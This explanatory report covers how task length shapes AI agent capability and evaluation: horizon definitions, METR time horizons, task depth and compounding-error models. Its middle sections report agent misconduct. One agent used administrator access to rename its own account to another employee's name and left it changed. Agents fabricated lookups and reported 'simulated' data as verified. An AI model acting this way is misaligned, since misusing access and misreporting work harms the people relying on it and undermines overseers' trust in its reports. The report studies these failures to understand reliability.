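# Short, chained and long-term tasks for AI systems: how task length shapes capability, risk, evaluation and oversight

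## Answers, agents and the idea of sorting tasks by length

Researchers often sort the tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do by length. A short task might be a question that a system answers in one reply. A long one might be a research project that runs for years, with each stage building on the last. Length matters because a system that handles short tasks well can still fail at long ones, and because a person who can easily check one answer cannot check thousands of linked steps the same way.

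### How a model answers and how an agent acts

Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words represented as numbers. Given a prompt, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the response is complete. Engineers call this use of a trained model inference.

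The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, describes the stages in which developers give the model its abilities beforehand. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Later stages refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code works. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The user waits longer but still receives a single response.

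A response on its own changes nothing outside the conversation. To act, a model needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains Codex, OpenAI's software agent, using the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness sends the request to the model along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model first produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. In this case, it is a command to display the current README. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The next output may be another tool call, perhaps an edit to the file. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message to the user,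 for instance that the diagram is in place. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Each round makes the prompt longer, but a model's context window limits the number of tokens, input and output together, that it can use in one inference call. When a Codex conversation passes a set size, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version and continues, which Bolin calls compaction. An agent can therefore work on a job much longer than its context window, at some risk of losing a detail that matters later. For this reason, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats task length and context length as independent properties, though people often confuse them.

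The word "agent" has more than one meaning. Chen and colleagues use it for the model and the way it is prompted, and treat the harness around it as separate. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as the model plus the harness. From here on, this report uses the wider definition, which is more practical because the effects of the model and the harness are hard to separate. A recurring finding in the survey is that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans and acts over multiple steps, and adds the condition that it does so with little or no human oversight.

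An agent produces more than its final message. By the time the user reads that the diagram is in place, the agent has already changed the file. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but it has succeeded only if the airline's database holds a reservation. Checking an agent therefore means looking at the state of the world after it has finished, and often also at the action record, which is the full log of what it did, saw and wrote.

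Developers compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an agent real bug reports from popular software projects written in Python. As Anthropic explains, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the tests that already worked.

### Three tasks of different length

A *single-response task* is one that an AI system finishes in one answer, which a person can judge before acting on it. For example, a patient might ask whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a blood-pressure drug. Acting on a wrong answer could do real harm, but the patient can read the whole answer and show it to a pharmacist before taking the painkiller.

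Now suppose a company's website logs some customers out whenever they change their password, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent has to find the relevant code, reproduce the problem, work out the cause, edit one or more files and run the project's tests. The edit depends on the diagnosis, which depends on having read the right files. If a test fails, the agent finds out within minutes and can try again. This is a *chained task*, with many dependent steps over hours or days and quick feedback along the way.

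Finding a new drug involves much longer chains of steps and much slower feedback. Researchers choose a biological target, usually a protein involved in a disease, then look for a molecule that acts on it, improve that molecule, test it in cells and animals, and finally try it in people. An AI system may contribute at any of these stages. Researchers at each stage take the earlier results as given, so a poor choice of target can go unnoticed through years of competent chemistry until a trial exposes it. One participant in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that researchers must spend months or even years on laboratory validation before they can prove that a new drug works. A *dependent project* is work of this sort, in which each stage builds on the last over months or years and the decisive feedback comes late.

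*Task horizon* here means the length of a task, counting only the steps that depend on one another. It is a property of the task and stays the same whichever system attempts it. Elapsed time alone does not distinguish short, chained and long-term tasks. A helpdesk system that answers ten thousand unrelated questions in a week is doing ten thousand single-response tasks, because no answer depends on another.

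### Cotra's training horizons

The labels "short", "medium" and "long" horizon come from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", roughly a model that could speed up economic growth tenfold, and when somebody could afford it. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* describes this as the first discussion of horizons in the literature that its authors know of.

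Training makes a vast number of small adjustments to a model, and each is useful only if one can tell whether it helped. Cotra's "effective horizon length" is a feature of this training process. It is the amount of data the model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change has made it better or worse. It is measured in subjective seconds. For a language model, the French AI safety centre CeSIA explains, a subjective second is the time the model takes to process the three or four words a person reads in a second.

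The horizon enters the estimate as a plain multiplier:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *K P*^α

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second, *H* is the effective horizon in subjective seconds and *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. *K* and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with model size. *K P*^α is the number of separate horizons' worth of experience that training requires. One of the report's examples is a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour, some 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations per subjective second, the formula gives about 2 × 10^25 operations, or $200 million at the price Cotra assumed for 2020. With a horizon of one second and everything else the same, training would cost 3,600 times less.

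Cotra considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible for a transformative model, and called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty in this part of the forecast. The report divides the range "somewhat arbitrarily" into three categories. Short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes), medium horizons from there to a million seconds (about 1.7 weeks), and long horizons from there to a billion seconds (about 32 years). The printed lower bound for the long category is 8.8 hours, but this is apparently a slip, since each category is supposed to span a factor of 1,000 and the stated median of one year fits only a lower bound of 1.7 weeks. The median estimate of training computation rose from about 10^31 operations for short horizons to 3 × 10^34 for medium and 10^38 for long.

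Cotra made a serious argument for long horizons. She thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that evolution had selected for over generations lasting months or years. There were also reasons to expect shorter horizons, since human feedback can stand in for distant consequences, and skills that a model learns on short problems may carry over to longer ones. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with bringing "time horizons" into common use, but judges its headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible.

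A training horizon and a task horizon can differ widely. A match of the video game Dota takes about twenty minutes, yet OpenAI's Dota program learned to play well with a training horizon of only about two minutes, largely because its fast tactical play made up for a mediocre grasp of strategy. Customer service calls last a few minutes, and Cotra guessed that the effective horizon for learning to handle them would be much shorter, since the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. The system must still complete the whole match or call. Cotra's concern with *feedback delay*, the time between an action and reliable evidence of whether it was right, also applies to working systems, because slow feedback makes them hard to correct as well as expensive to train.

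### Ngo's time-limited experts

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, used task length to define a spectrum of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system that matches humans across most intellectual work. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) defines a "*t*-AGI" as a system that outperforms the majority of human experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert has time *t* per task. People had long argued about when AI would become AGI as if there were a single threshold.

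A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects in a picture or answering a trivia question. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as looking up facts and answering questions about a short passage, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-day AGI at developing a new app or reviewing a scientific paper. A one-month AGI would have to be better at founding a start-up or writing a new operating system, and a one-year AGI at more or less everything. In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from one-hour AGIs. He based this partly on Cotra's model, which implied that training for long tasks takes far more computation, and partly on the observation that even people find it hard to stay coherent over time.

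This *t* measures a system and sets a very high bar by comparing it with most experts on most tasks, whereas a task horizon describes a single task, regardless of who or what can do it. The two also differ because Ngo counts all the hours an expert spends, whether or not the later hours depend on the earlier ones. A commenter under the post raised this issue with two jobs that might each take a person a month. The first was summarising a 10,000-page book, which the commenter expected AI to manage soon, partly because the work can be done in parallel. The second was original research on a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), where the person spends the month building up concepts that nobody has written down and that every later judgement relies on. Ngo agreed that AI would not become capable of every one-month task at the same time, but still expected the dates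 to be closer together than people would otherwise think.

The objection seems right about classification. Two jobs of equal duration can have very different task horizons, and Ngo allows for this in the post, noting that projects of more than a year almost always break down into parts that do not need the full context. Human working time is still a convenient measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and where Cotra now works, rates a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need, and uses these ratings to derive a "time horizon" for each AI system (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

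### Where authors draw the lines

There is no standard boundary between short and long tasks, and papers classify the repair of software faults differently. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) classifies a task as short if it takes a person up to 5 minutes, medium if it takes 5 to 30, long if it takes 30 to 120, and very long if it takes more. It lists SWE-bench, the family of fault-fixing tests described above, under short-horizon benchmarks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls a single pull request (one proposed change to a project's code) "short-form", because attempts at the tasks in its own benchmark average 27 million tokens. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), however, describes debugging a program that spans several files as inherently long-horizon. In the three-way division above, it is a chained task, the middle class.

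*BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology at the scale of a whole research study, describes earlier tests in the field, many of them question-and-answer tests, as relatively short-horizon. One of the newer tests it cites, SpatialBench-Long, has tasks that take between 2 and 45 minutes.

Some of this is loose labelling, but task length is also hard to define consistently across fields. Wang, Bai and colleagues point out that a robot-control agent can break down after a handful of sequential actions, while a web-browsing agent copes well with the same number, so no single step count defines a long task in every field. Instead of counting steps, Wang, Wen and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems across repeated interactions.

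That is close to the idea behind the three classes, which are based on dependence and feedback, with duration only as a rough guide. The classes are a working tool, and three examples are not enough to set exact criteria. Some tasks will fit badly, such as a software change that passes every test but corrupts customer records months later. It looks like a chained task to the agent that wrote it, but like something longer to the people who have to find the cause.

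## What makes a task long

A task can be long because it would take a person a week, requires hundreds of actions, involves an enormous amount of text, or has an outcome that nobody learns for years. These properties often occur together, so people use one word for all of them. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on testing agents, lists five meanings of "long horizon": the fewest useful actions a task requires, the number of milestones that somebody could check separately, the depth of the dependency chain, the duration of the agent's run, and the amount of earlier history the model can see. The time a person would need and the delay before feedback are two more. A task can be long by one of these measures and short by the others.

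### Human time

*Human time* is how long a skilled person needs to do the task. It puts debugging, machine learning research and breaking into a server on one familiar scale, and it stays the same when a new model comes out. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

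A task's measured length depends heavily on which professional does the work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed maintainers and outside contractors on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Both groups attempted only four of the same issues, but the gap was large, with contractors taking between 5 and 18 times longer. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions could be merged without changes. AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

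The time a task takes people can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, 44% of the workflows that people considered easy were hard for agents, often because they required close timing between seeing something on the screen and acting on it. Conversely, Ord (2025) notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that AI quickly does some things that would take people an extremely long time. For the longest tasks, human times are also mostly estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's suite, of which only five have measured human times.

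### Steps, tokens and clock time

Step counts are less objective than they look, because someone has to decide what counts as a step. A single command can change hundreds of files, as Peng and colleagues point out, while finding one fault can take many turns. When several agents work at once, the count may include every agent's steps or only the longest sequence. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a test of agents working in parallel, reports only the longest sequence under the heading "steps".

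Tokens are easier to count because the software logs them. The longest attempt at the software tasks of Desai and colleagues used 877 million tokens, more than thirty times the average. But a harness sends the growing conversation back to the model in every round, so a total can include the same text many times. If each of 100 rounds adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt, the final conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the total input is about 5 million. A large total also doesn't imply that the decisions were difficult. Wang, Wen and colleagues mention a simulated vending-machine business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple.

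Clock time depends on the system as much as on the task. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same set of tasks in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. Successful runs took 6.1 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 45.8 minutes with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash. An agent can also spend most of the time idle. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents over simulated weeks, and one of its tasks is a daily news digest. The agent should wake up once a day for this task, so three weeks of it may amount to only 21 short jobs.

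### Steps required and steps taken

The number of steps logged in a run can be far higher than the number the task required. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that was told to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator access to the company chat and used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting.

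The run ended after 98 actions and 22 minutes with nothing copied. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent. One renamed the account, and the agent never restored the original name. The other sent the message to the wrong person. The run was long as measured by its log, but the task needed only a question, a reply and a few commands.

*Required steps* are those that even an agent that makes no mistakes must take to complete the task, and *realized steps* are those that an agent takes in a particular run. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. To exclude such failures, Wang, Bai and colleagues define a task's "intrinsic horizon" as the smallest number of effective actions an optimal agent would need to complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight actions,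 from the search to the checkout, no matter how often a real agent misuses the price filter. A task horizon likewise counts required steps. For judging harm, though, the number of outside changes may be more informative than the number of steps, since two of the 98 actions here did all the lasting damage.

### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish between task length, context length and long-term memory. Task length is a property of the task, and context length is a property of the model. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system and concerns whether information from one step or session is still available in a later one.

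Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory can each occur without the others. A harness that uses compaction can run a long task in a short context window. A model with a huge context window has no real long-term memory if every session starts blank. An assistant that remembers a user's preferences has long-term memory, even if it only handles unrelated short requests.

The distinction helps to find the cause of a failure. If the whole history fits into the context, the model may still overlook part of it. If the history does not fit, compaction may have caused the failure. Information kept for a later task may be out of date when the system retrieves it.

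*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also distinguishes the length of a task from both how long one computer process runs and how often a person checks on the agent. An agent that someone checks every hour could be doing a five-minute task or a five-week one.

### Total work and the longest chain

Peng and colleagues compare two programming jobs. The first is a hundred independent renames. The second is a migration, in which the programmer changes the structure of a database, then the code that stores data in it, then the interface through which other programs request the data, and finally those programs. The renames may involve more operations, but each change in the migration has to fit the one before it.

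One can draw any such job as a diagram, with an arrow from each operation to every operation that uses its output. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the two quantities that follow:

elapsed time = the largest value, over all paths through the diagram, of Σ *t*(*o*) for the operations *o* on that path

total cost = Σ *c*(*o*) for all operations *o* in the diagram

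Here *t*(*o*) is the time an operation takes and *c*(*o*) is its cost. Adding workers cannot make the job shorter than its longest path. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) observes that if one branch is much longer than the rest, launching more agents does not shorten it.

METR applies the same reasoning to a person who solves 1,000 mathematics problems in a row, each taking an hour. The work totals 1,000 hours, but the longest chain is one hour because 1,000 people could each solve one problem at the same time. METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. It treats a search for specific details in ten million words of text the same way, since many readers could divide up the text. The search may require a very long context if one model has to read everything at once, but it is still a short task. Debugging a complex system is METR's example of a task that does take many hours,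 because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

The thousand problems would count as long under Wang, Bai and colleagues' measure. One of their methods for lengthening a task is to combine independent ones, and they add the separate horizons together, plus an allowance for coordination. The allowance makes sense because tasks that seem independent can interfere with each other. A robot that has stacked some cubes, for example, must check that it did not knock over a cylinder on the same table. Peng and colleagues warn that repetitive work can also become dependent when it all passes through one context window. METR's verdict on the thousand problems therefore holds if somebody hands them out separately, but if one agent works through them in a single conversation, a mistake in the tenth could affect the nine-hundredth.

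Huang and colleagues measured how much real dependence there is in terminal tasks. They define a task's *work* as the number of operations it would take if one already knew the state of the machine. Its *depth* is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent cannot choose the next commands until it has read the last output. In symbols,

*D*\* = min over π of max over *e* of *n*_π(*e*)

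where π is a strategy for choosing commands, *e* is one of the starting states that the instructions leave open, and *n*_π(*e*) is the number of turns that the strategy needs from that state. Depth is therefore the fewest turns that are enough whichever state the agent finds. A hundred commands that the agent can write down in advance may need only one turn. Even steps that use each other's output can share a turn, provided that a script can pass the output along and the agent has foreseen the possible outcomes. An unfamiliar error message forces a new turn, because somebody has to read it.

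The researchers told agents how many turns they had, from 1 to 80, and stopped them at that limit. They estimated each task's depth as the smallest limit under which either of two models passed. Of 296 solved tasks from four computer-generated collections, 94% needed three turns or fewer. In two of the collections, nearly nine in ten solved tasks needed only one turn, so an agent could issue every command before seeing any results. Without a limit, agents took many more turns, largely out of habit. On 88 tasks from one collection, the median depth was 1, but Google's Gemini took a median of 8 turns.

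Huang and colleagues built 105 tasks, each with several stages. Each stage contains a problem that shows up only when the agent runs the commands, and the next stage uses the result. Among the 54 tasks that their main test model solved, the median depth was 40 turns and the median reference solution had 315 lines. In two existing collections made or reviewed by people, deeper tasks had lower pass rates even after the researchers controlled for the amount of work. Once they controlled for depth, the number of turns a model took did not further predict pass rates.

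A measured depth is an estimate that depends on the models and harness used in the test. It also depends on what the agent could not have known at the start, so the same task might be shallower for an agent that knew a particular piece of software better. Peng and colleagues, who count stages instead of turns, argue that neither work nor depth is intrinsic to a task, because both depend on how someone has divided it up. By their count the database migration is four stages deep, but an agent that already knew the code might write all four changes in one turn. A task horizon is a property of the task only after one has defined a step and specified what information the agent starts with.

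### Feedback delay

A chain of forty steps is far easier to complete if the agent learns after each step whether it worked. Peng and colleagues give the example of a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does. The same edits may be easy when a failing test points to the fault, and difficult when no feedback comes until all the parts are combined at the end.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The forecast covers only tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas.

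A decision at the other extreme takes two minutes and proves right or wrong years later. For example, a borrower might ask an AI system whether to fix a mortgage rate for ten years, read the reply and sign. This takes very few steps and tokens, and very little human time or clock time. The borrower can judge the reasoning before signing but cannot know how interest rates will move. If no further work builds on the answer, this is a short task with an uncertain result.

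A drug company could write down its choice of biological target just as quickly, but years of chemistry would then depend on that choice. Late feedback does the most damage when a lot of work is done before it arrives.

### Criteria for the three classes

Dependence and feedback delay make the definitions of the three classes more precise. A step here is an action whose result comes back from outside the model, such as running a command or an experiment, or messaging a person. So the reasoning a model writes before it answers does not count as a chain of steps.

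- In a **single-response task**, no later step waits for the result of the answer. The system usually needs seconds or minutes, although human time can be much longer: a proof that would take a mathematician a week belongs here if it arrives in one reply that somebody can check.
- In a **chained task**, the right choice at many steps depends on earlier results, and reliable evidence about most steps arrives before the agent has built much on them.
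- In a **dependent project**, the decisive evidence about early stages arrives only after later stages rest on them.

When duration and feedback would put a task in different categories, feedback determines the category. A two-month software rewrite with thorough tests every few minutes is a chained task. METR's thousand problems, handed out separately, are a thousand single-response tasks if each needs only one reply. The mortgage question is a single-response task with unusually late feedback. The agent that renamed its account had been given a small chained task, and its 81 turns of waiting did not make the task longer.

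The table places the three examples from the beginning on each measure. The entries are rough orders of magnitude.

| Measure | Painkiller question | Website logout fault | New drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Minutes for a pharmacist | Minutes for a maintainer, an hour or more for a newcomer | Years for a team |
| Required steps | One answer | Several to a few dozen | Thousands, in several stages |
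| Tokens processed | Hundreds or thousands | Tens of thousands to millions | No useful total, as the work involves many people and systems |
| Clock time | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Years |
| Longest dependent chain | One step | Read, diagnose, edit and test, repeated after each failure | Target, molecule, improvement, tests in cells and animals, trials in people |
| Feedback delay | Minutes, if the patient asks a pharmacist | Minutes, from the project's tests | Months for laboratory results, years for trials |
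| Context and memory | Short context, no memory between sessions | May outgrow one context window | Records that last across years, teams and systems |
| Class | Single-response task | Chained task | Dependent project |

Human time is the measure of length that fits drug development least well. One of the designers of METR's measure, writing for METR (2026), describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace, and adds that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration. A project that occupies several hundred people for ten years does not have a "human time" in the sense that a bug fix by one engineer does.

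### Degrees or kinds?

One objection is that there is no natural dividing line between short and long tasks. Huang and colleagues measured depths from a single turn to more than 80, and Wang, Bai and colleagues found that the number of steps at which agents break down differs from field to field.

A more serious version of the objection is that the measures vary independently. Peng and colleagues propose testing agents on four kinds of task, combining shallow or deep chains with easy or hard individual stages. Adding early or late feedback would make eight combinations, too many for three classes to cover. Ranking tasks by any single kind of length would also miss the effect of these combinations. When Huang and colleagues divided the human-made and human-reviewed tasks by work and depth, only those high on both were harder. These tasks averaged the 29th percentile for pass rate, compared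 with the 53rd to 59th for the other groups.

The objection is right about measurement. Benchmarks should report depth, work, human time and feedback delay as separate numbers, and nobody should expect a system's success rate to drop suddenly at the border between two classes. One could even stop sorting tasks by length. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, defines its subject by the delegated objective and by whether the outcome meets the requirements, regardless of how long the agent runs. That definition suits a customer who cares only about the finished product.

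A supervisor needs to know when a mistake can still be caught, and by whom. With a single response, the reader can catch it before it has any effect. In a chained task, a test or a reviewer can catch it along the way, and usually only a few steps have to be redone. In a dependent project, people may discover it only after building years of work on it. These kinds of task call for different precautions, even though the boundaries between them aren't sharp. For a task near a boundary, it is more important to work out when evidence about each stage will arrive, and how much will already depend on that stage by then, than to choose a label.

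## Why success falls as a chain of steps grows

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the odds at the next, the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*n*

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of completing 100 of them. Setting *p*^*n* equal to a target success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the length of chain at which success falls to that target:

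*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Steps right (*p*) | Success over 100 steps | Length at 80% success | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 2 steps | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 steps | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

When *p* is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

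The formula assumes that nobody repairs a mistake, that mistakes are independent, and that a step is no harder in a long task than in a short one. None of these assumptions holds exactly, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

### Small gains per step

Under this model, an agent that completes a 100-step chain half the time gets 99.31% of steps right. Doubling that length to 200 steps requires 99.65%, and doubling it again requires 99.83%. On a test of single steps, progress would appear to slow almost to nothing, even though the length kept doubling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that short tests can understate the value of further investment in AI models. For unreliable models, better accuracy per step adds little length. Going from 50% to 80% extends the chain an agent can complete half the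 time from one step to about three.

The researchers tested how well models carry out a long series of easy steps, using a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fail that often. Larger models completed more turns before reaching that failure rate, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

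Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the model's own earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse models of every size did, an effect the paper calls "self-conditioning". A possible reason is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

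Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps within one answer. In tests of the leading models of 2025, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not reliably add more than six numbers at once, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 with a success rate of at least 80%, or about one error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where an agent has many possible actions and often several correct plans, but self-conditioning also appeared in more realistic tests, including simulated online shopping.

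### A half-life for agents

People usually know how many hours a job takes, not how many steps. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human time, *p*^*n* becomes an exponential decline with time, like radioactive decay. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposes this model for METR's results:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

*S*(*t*) is the agent's success rate on tasks that take a person time *t*, and *T*₅₀ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The *hazard rate*, which is constant in this model, is the chance that the agent fails in the next minute of work, given no failure so far. A minute of work means work that would take a person one minute, however fast the agent runs.

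Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If *T*₅₀ is the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, the length at which it succeeds at rate *s* is *T*₅₀ × ln *s* / ln 0.5. The agent therefore succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as *T*₅₀, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

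METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its original study, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. The half-life model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% success rate, which is within the margin of error. Ord judged by eye that the half-life model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

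A constant hazard rate fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. This may be because people are better than AI systems at correcting their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the data combine people of different ability, which would produce a slower decline even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

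### Repairing mistakes

Suppose checks catch and correct 90% of an agent's mistakes. At *p* = 0.99, the share of steps left wrong drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. These checks improve the chance of success as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes. This assumes that the corrections work and that the checks cover the kinds of mistake the agent makes.

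*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that METR attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents complete mainly to reliability and error recovery. The review also describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which most agents struggle to detect and undo a mistake they made deep into a long run.

Wang, Wen and colleagues had the AI model Claude read the complete logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them answering research questions, and trace each failure to the error that first caused it. In the 88 runs where they could measure when that error occurred, the median was 18% of the way through. Forty-two percent of the errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and another 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup that never took place.

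In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief.

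All of these runs failed, so they don't show how often agents repair mistakes in successful runs. The classification also lacks a proper human check, although Claude placed the error within one step of an independent human label in 59% of the runs that had one. The early median suggests that agents are especially prone to mistakes while planning, but it may partly reflect how the researchers measured position. A failing agent often continues long after its mistake, like the one that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply, and each extra turn makes the mistake look earlier.

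Self-conditioning makes repair harder, because an agent has to fix its mistake just when its accuracy is lowest. It does not make the *p*^*n* formula too optimistic, because under that formula the task has already failed at the first mistake.

The same distinction matters for *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a study of nine models on four kinds of artificial task. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and Mittal concludes that the hazard rate rises. But these averages include steps taken after a mistake, and Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered from mistakes. This alone would lower accuracy late in a run, even if the chance of a *first* mistake never changed.

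### Mistakes that come together

An agent that misunderstands a database may get every query wrong, so its mistakes are not independent. In the extreme case, an agent gets every step right on 99% of tasks and every step wrong on the other 1%. It averages 99% of steps right and completes 99% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if its mistakes were independent. For a given average, an agent completes more tasks when its mistakes are concentrated in a few tasks than when they are spread over many.

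Repeated attempts at the same tasks show how strongly failures cluster on particular tasks. In results cited by Khanal and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 61% of simulated customer service tasks on a single attempt. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the model would succeed on all eight of eight attempts only 2% of the time. It actually did so 25% of the time, so it must have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data that shows a similar pattern. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

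These differences between tasks complicate the question of whether the hazard rate is constant. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had added one parameter, *k*, to the model:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

When *k* = 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rate falls during a task if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37.

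The change affects predictions most at success rates far from 50%. For an agent with a 50% length of ten hours, the predicted success rate on a 40-hour task is 6% with a constant hazard rate but 20% with *k* = 0.6. The length at which it succeeds 99% of the time drops from nearly nine minutes to about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the new one and gives a 99% length about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, although much useful work requires it.

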